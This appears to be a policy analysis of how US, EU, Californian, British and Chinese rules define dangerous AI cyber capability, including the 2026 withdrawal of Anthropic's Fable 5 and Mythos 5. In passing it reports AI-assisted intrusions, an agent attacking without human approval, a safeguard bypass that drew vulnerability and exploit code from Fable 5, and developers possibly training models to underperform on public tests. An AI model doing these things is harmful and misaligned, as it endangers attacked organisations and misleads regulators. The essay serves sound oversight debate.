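President Joe Biden's *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* introduced the term "dual-use foundation model" for a large, general-purpose model that was good at tasks posing a serious risk to security, the economy or public health, or that someone could easily modify to be good at them. One of the order's three examples was enabling "powerful offensive cyber operations through automated vulnerability discovery and exploitation" against many kinds of target. A model counted even if its developer had added safeguards, so Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which are the same model with different safeguards, would have had the same status.

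The order contained no test for this ability, so it used the amount of computation in training as a temporary substitute. Anyone training a model with more than 10^26 operations had to tell the Commerce Department how they were protecting it from theft and what their safety tests had found, including tests of its ability to find vulnerabilities and write exploits. Developers did not need permission to release a model, even after reporting an alarming result.

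President Donald Trump revoked the order on his first day in office, as NYU Stern's *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* notes.

### The EU Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". It presumes that a model poses this risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American figure. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) describes one way to meet the duties. Signing is voluntary, but according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, regulators will assume that a developer that follows the Code is complying with the Act. Most of the large American developers signed, though Meta refused.

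Signatories must assess four risks for every such model, including "cyber offence", which means enabling "large-scale sophisticated cyber-attacks, including on critical systems". The definition covers making attacks both much easier for newcomers and much more damaging, so a model can pose this risk even if a person directs the attack.

A signatory has to do the following:

- **Set risk tiers** based on what models can do. The tiers must be measurable, and at least one must lie beyond the company's current models. The company also estimates when it will reach the next tier.
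- **Test the model** at least as skilfully as the attackers it is worried about would use it, normally with independent evaluators as well as its own staff.
- **Decide whether the risk is acceptable**, with a safety margin, and stop or restrict the release if it is not.
- **Report to the EU's AI Office** before release, explaining the decision.
- **Report serious incidents** within two days of learning that its model was involved in a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or five days for a serious cybersecurity breach.

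An intrusion like GTG-1002's would probably count as a serious breach. Anthropic published its account about two months after detecting the group, so the AI Office could learn of such attacks much earlier than the public.

Google's current threshold fits poorly with the Code's requirement for measurable tiers. Google signed the Code, but two months after the Code was published, the company replaced its threshold of a tenfold cut in attackers' costs with "sufficient uplift". Google may have given the AI Office a more exact threshold, since signatories must submit their frameworks unredacted, though the public may see only a summary.

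Developers still judge their own models under the Code, but the Commission can challenge their assessments. Under the Act, it can request that a company restrict or recall a model, and it can fine the company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover. It is unclear whether the Commission has enough experts to do this well. In a statement published with the European Commission's *Safety and Security Chapter*, the chairs who led the drafting asked for the AI Office's safety unit to grow to 100 people. They also warned that the computing threshold would soon cover hundreds of models, although they had written the rules for about 5 to 15 companies.

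### California's definition of catastrophic risk

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act took effect in January 2026. It covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and its main duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish and follow a safety framework that includes the thresholds they use to identify catastrophic risks. They must also publish a report with each new model and tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

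A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage or loss, in a single incident. A cyberattack that causes this much harm counts only if the model carries it out with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision".

That condition excludes most of the serious cases on record. GTG-1002's operators approved each main step, and the extortionist who used Claude against 17 organisations chose the targets and gave the orders. Even if either attack had caused $2 billion in damage, it would not have met the cyber part of California's definition. Exploit_agent, which attacks without approval, fits that definition much better.

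The words "single incident" could also exclude large losses spread across many victims. Suppose an automated system broke into 20,000 small companies and cost each of them $60,000. The total would be $1.2 billion, but a court might treat the break-ins as 20,000 incidents, each far below the limit. This is the kind of harm cheap, unreliable agents seem most likely to cause.

The table compares the two sets of rules with the American orders of 2023 and 2026.

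| Rule | Cyber capability described | Models covered | Who sets the level | Main duty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US order, 2023 (revoked) | Automated discovery and exploitation of flaws in many targets | Over 10^26 operations, as an interim rule | Government, which set only the interim figure | Report test results |
| EU Code, 2025 | Enabling large-scale, sophisticated attacks | Presumed above 10^25 operations | Developer | Release only if the risk is acceptable |
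| California, 2025 | Attack by a model without meaningful human oversight | Over 10^26 operations | Developer | Publish a framework and follow it |
| US order, June 2026 | "Advanced cyber capabilities" | Those the government designates | Director of the National Security Agency | None; early access is voluntary |

In the earlier example of a student and a water company, the model finds and exploits an unknown flaw, but the student has to direct the rest of the attack. The EU's definition covers this case because the model has made a serious attack possible for a beginner, while California's excludes it because the student is supervising. Developers' own thresholds differ in the same way.

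### Britain and China

Britain has not put a cyber threshold into law. The UK government's *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025) is voluntary and covers attacks on AI systems, such as tampering with training data. The earlier *A call for views on the cyber security of AI* said the work focused on risks to AI, not "the cyber security risks that stem from AI". AISI tests for those risks, but it depends on developers' cooperation and cannot stop a release.

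China's 2023 rules on generative AI require a security assessment before release for public services that could sway opinion or mobilise people, so the requirement depends on a service's potential political influence, not its hacking ability. China's 2024 safety framework warned about AI-assisted attacks, but it is guidance and sets no level of cyber capability at which a developer must stop.

### The order of June 2026

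The Trump administration opposed such rules when it took office. A&O Shearman's *Trump administration issues executive order on AI and cybersecurity* attributes the administration's change of approach to Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber, which showed what models like these might do to critical infrastructure.

On 2 June 2026 Trump signed the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It directed officials to develop a classified process for testing models' cyber capabilities and to set the level at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) makes that decision after consulting other officials.

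Officials also had 60 days to design a voluntary framework. Under it, a developer could ask whether its model was covered, give the government access for up to 30 days, and help choose the "trusted partners" who would get the model next. The 30 days come before release to those partners, so public release might come much later. The order expressly does not authorise any mandatory licence or approval.

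To help defenders, the order also set up a clearinghouse to coordinate the search for flaws and the distribution of fixes. It directed officials to expand access to cyber tools, including covered models where appropriate, for operators such as rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities.

### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Ten days later, the Commerce Department barred all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which Anthropic had released three days earlier. The ban also covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic employees. Anthropic had no quick way to check users' nationality, so it withdrew the models from everyone.

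According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the government's letter gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic later explained that Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw.

Anthropic repeated the tests with other models. Several less capable ones found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tried, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the demonstration. If that is right, the technique gave attackers no more help than they already had, so it would not have crossed any developer's threshold that counts only additional help. But Anthropic ran the comparison itself, and the government has not published its account.

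Only Fable 5's safeguards keep the public from using its full hacking abilities, so the government may have worried that a bypass found within days could be a sign of worse ones to come, even if its first results were trivial. Anthropic replied that the bypass was narrow, that nobody had found a universal jailbreak, and that banning every model with a narrow one would stop nearly all new releases. The last point is a persuasive objection to a general rule, but it is weaker for a model whose unrestricted version Anthropic had kept from the public because it was so good at hacking.

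Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, reports that officials also worried more broadly about misuse by military or intelligence agencies in China, Russia and other countries, and that the director of the CIA compared the most advanced models to nuclear weapons.

The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June, and both models returned the next day, though Mythos 5 was available only to approved users. By then, Anthropic had trained a classifier that blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time. In a letter seen by Reuters, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity and cooperate with the government on these and future models. Sobhan notes that Lutnick also kept the right to reimpose the restrictions if the company broke these commitments. Anthropic describes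 its cooperation as voluntary, but that is hard to accept when stopping could lead to another ban.

### The limited release of GPT-5.6

While Anthropic's models were still offline, the White House Offices of the National Cyber Director and of Science and Technology Policy asked OpenAI to give GPT-5.6 only to government-approved partners, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). This was the first time the US government had asked an American developer to restrict a model before its release. The officials cited security concerns, and no more specific reason is public.

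OpenAI began a limited preview on 26 June at what it said was the government's request. It had told officials which partners were taking part. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had planned to launch the model openly that day and called the request "bad news". By 8 July the administration had agreed to a broad launch, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. The delay was short, but OpenAI had waited for the government's approval before launching the model broadly, as it would under a licensing law.

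### The case for stepping in

Governments have a good reason to want this power. A developer profits from releasing a model, while other people suffer most of the harm if criminals use it to shut down a hospital. The NSA also knows more than any developer about how targets are defended and what foreign attackers can already do, so it may be better at judging how much a model would help attackers. It could apply one test to every company, whereas OpenAI, Google and Anthropic each use their own.

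NYU Stern argues that a government benchmark that can measure when a model becomes dangerous is a firmer basis for reviewing models than Biden's order was. Mandatory reviews would need such a benchmark to work, but the June order does not authorise them.

The critics mostly accept that officials must sometimes be able to act, and much of the dispute is about how the government used its power. Anthropic wrote on the day of the ban that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a fair and transparent process set out in law. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, concedes that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate.

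### Was it legal?

The Commerce Department relied on export law, which was not written for chatbots. The rules cover "deemed exports", in which someone releases controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* gives reasons to doubt that using Fable counts. Users receive answers, but not the model's code or its weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. The department had also earlier treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules and said that the mere possibility of access to a technology does not release it.

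The government's best reply is distillation, in which a rival collects enough of a model's answers to train a similar one. Some of the technology does get out this way. But the rules on deemed exports exclude compiled programs, even though a skilled engineer can partly reconstruct the original code from them, so it would be odd to treat a model's answers more strictly.

The letter was also weak because it cited a rule about military-intelligence users from particular countries, including Russia and China, but applied the ban to foreigners from all countries. A control category covering model weights might have given the ban a firmer legal basis, but the same administration had rescinded the rule that would have created one. A legal technology company sued on 23 June, a week before the department lifted the controls.

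The possibility of court review gave developers little protection in June, because Anthropic had to comply within hours and OpenAI agreed to a request that courts had no reason to review. Just Security argued that courts would quickly block a mandatory permit system without a basis in statute, which may be true of a formal system.

### Secret criteria

Some of the procedure is public, including who designates a covered model and how long the government may have early access to it, but the tests, the passing score and the list of designated models are secret. A developer can ask about its own model, but outsiders can't check whether officials treat similar models alike.

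Officials finished the voluntary framework in August but did not publish it. Stan (2026) reports in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that a coalition from the left and right wanted it released, and that most open-source developers had not been shown it. This secrecy favors large companies that have read the framework and can plan for it over small ones that have to guess what it contains.

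Secrecy also makes it impossible to rule out favouritism. The administration was already in a legal fight with Anthropic over military use of Claude and had tried to label the company a "supply chain risk". One commentator in Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* suspected that the ban was part of this feud and called the system "arbitrary" and "post-hoc". OpenAI's model also faced limits, which counts somewhat against that theory, although OpenAI received a request rather than a ban.

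There is a reasonable argument for keeping the test questions secret, since developers could train models to do badly on published questions and detailed cyber tasks might help attackers. That argument does not justify hiding the rules about who must do what, or how officials reach a decision.

Anthropic has proposed part of a public standard for judging how serious a jailbreak is. It would score how far the technique takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack, and how easy it is to discover. Anthropic says the Amazon technique would score very low on the first criterion. An agreed scale would at least have given the company and the government a common basis for their dispute.

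### What the ban cost defenders

Only Project Glasswing's participants had Mythos 5, so almost everyone who lost access when it was withdrawn was a defender. A group of American organisations regained access two weeks later, after 26 June. On 30 June Anthropic was still negotiating access for other partners, including foreign ones. An open letter, as summarised by the consultancy Tech Jacks Solutions, also complained that attackers using open models faced no restrictions.

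The ban lasted only two weeks, and nobody has shown that an attack succeeded because of it. The lasting damage may be to planning, since a hospital that relies on a model to check its software needs to know that the model will be available next month. Foreign customers have more reason to worry because the ban was aimed at them. Sobhan reports that some European lawmakers called Washington's power a "kill switch". The June order had promised defenders better access, but the ban reduced it.

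### Is it a licensing system?

Critics from different political camps say that AI developers in effect need government approval. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation, says the June order created an involuntary approval system in practice. The Center for American Progress argues that no single step amounted to licensing but that together the steps did, because the ban on Anthropic's models implicitly threatened every other developer.

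The description fits the events of June and July well, but less certainly describes a permanent system. A licensing regime normally has a rule about who needs a licence, and the administration denies having one. On 22 September Trump again defended a hands-off policy by pointing to competition with China (Johnson, 2026, *Citing China, President Trump doubles down on hands-off approach to AI regulation*). Axios' *AI+ Government* uses the phrase "shadow AI policy", which is perhaps more accurate, since officials intervene case by case and companies have to infer the rules.

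Conner (2026) wrote in *The Many Open Questions* on 13 October that the framework was still unpublished and that it was unclear which models it covered. It was also unclear whether a developer in the programme could share a model with foreign governments. If developers could not, AISI might lose the early access that much of the public evidence about cyber capability depends on.

Conner, who also wrote the Center for American Progress article, wants Congress to give the president a temporary power to restrict a model, subject to public disclosure, court review and possibly a congressional override. Two bills, the Frontier Act and the AI Kill Switch Act, are early attempts at parts of this. A time limit would be especially useful for cyber capability, because restricting one model achieves less once open models can do the same things.
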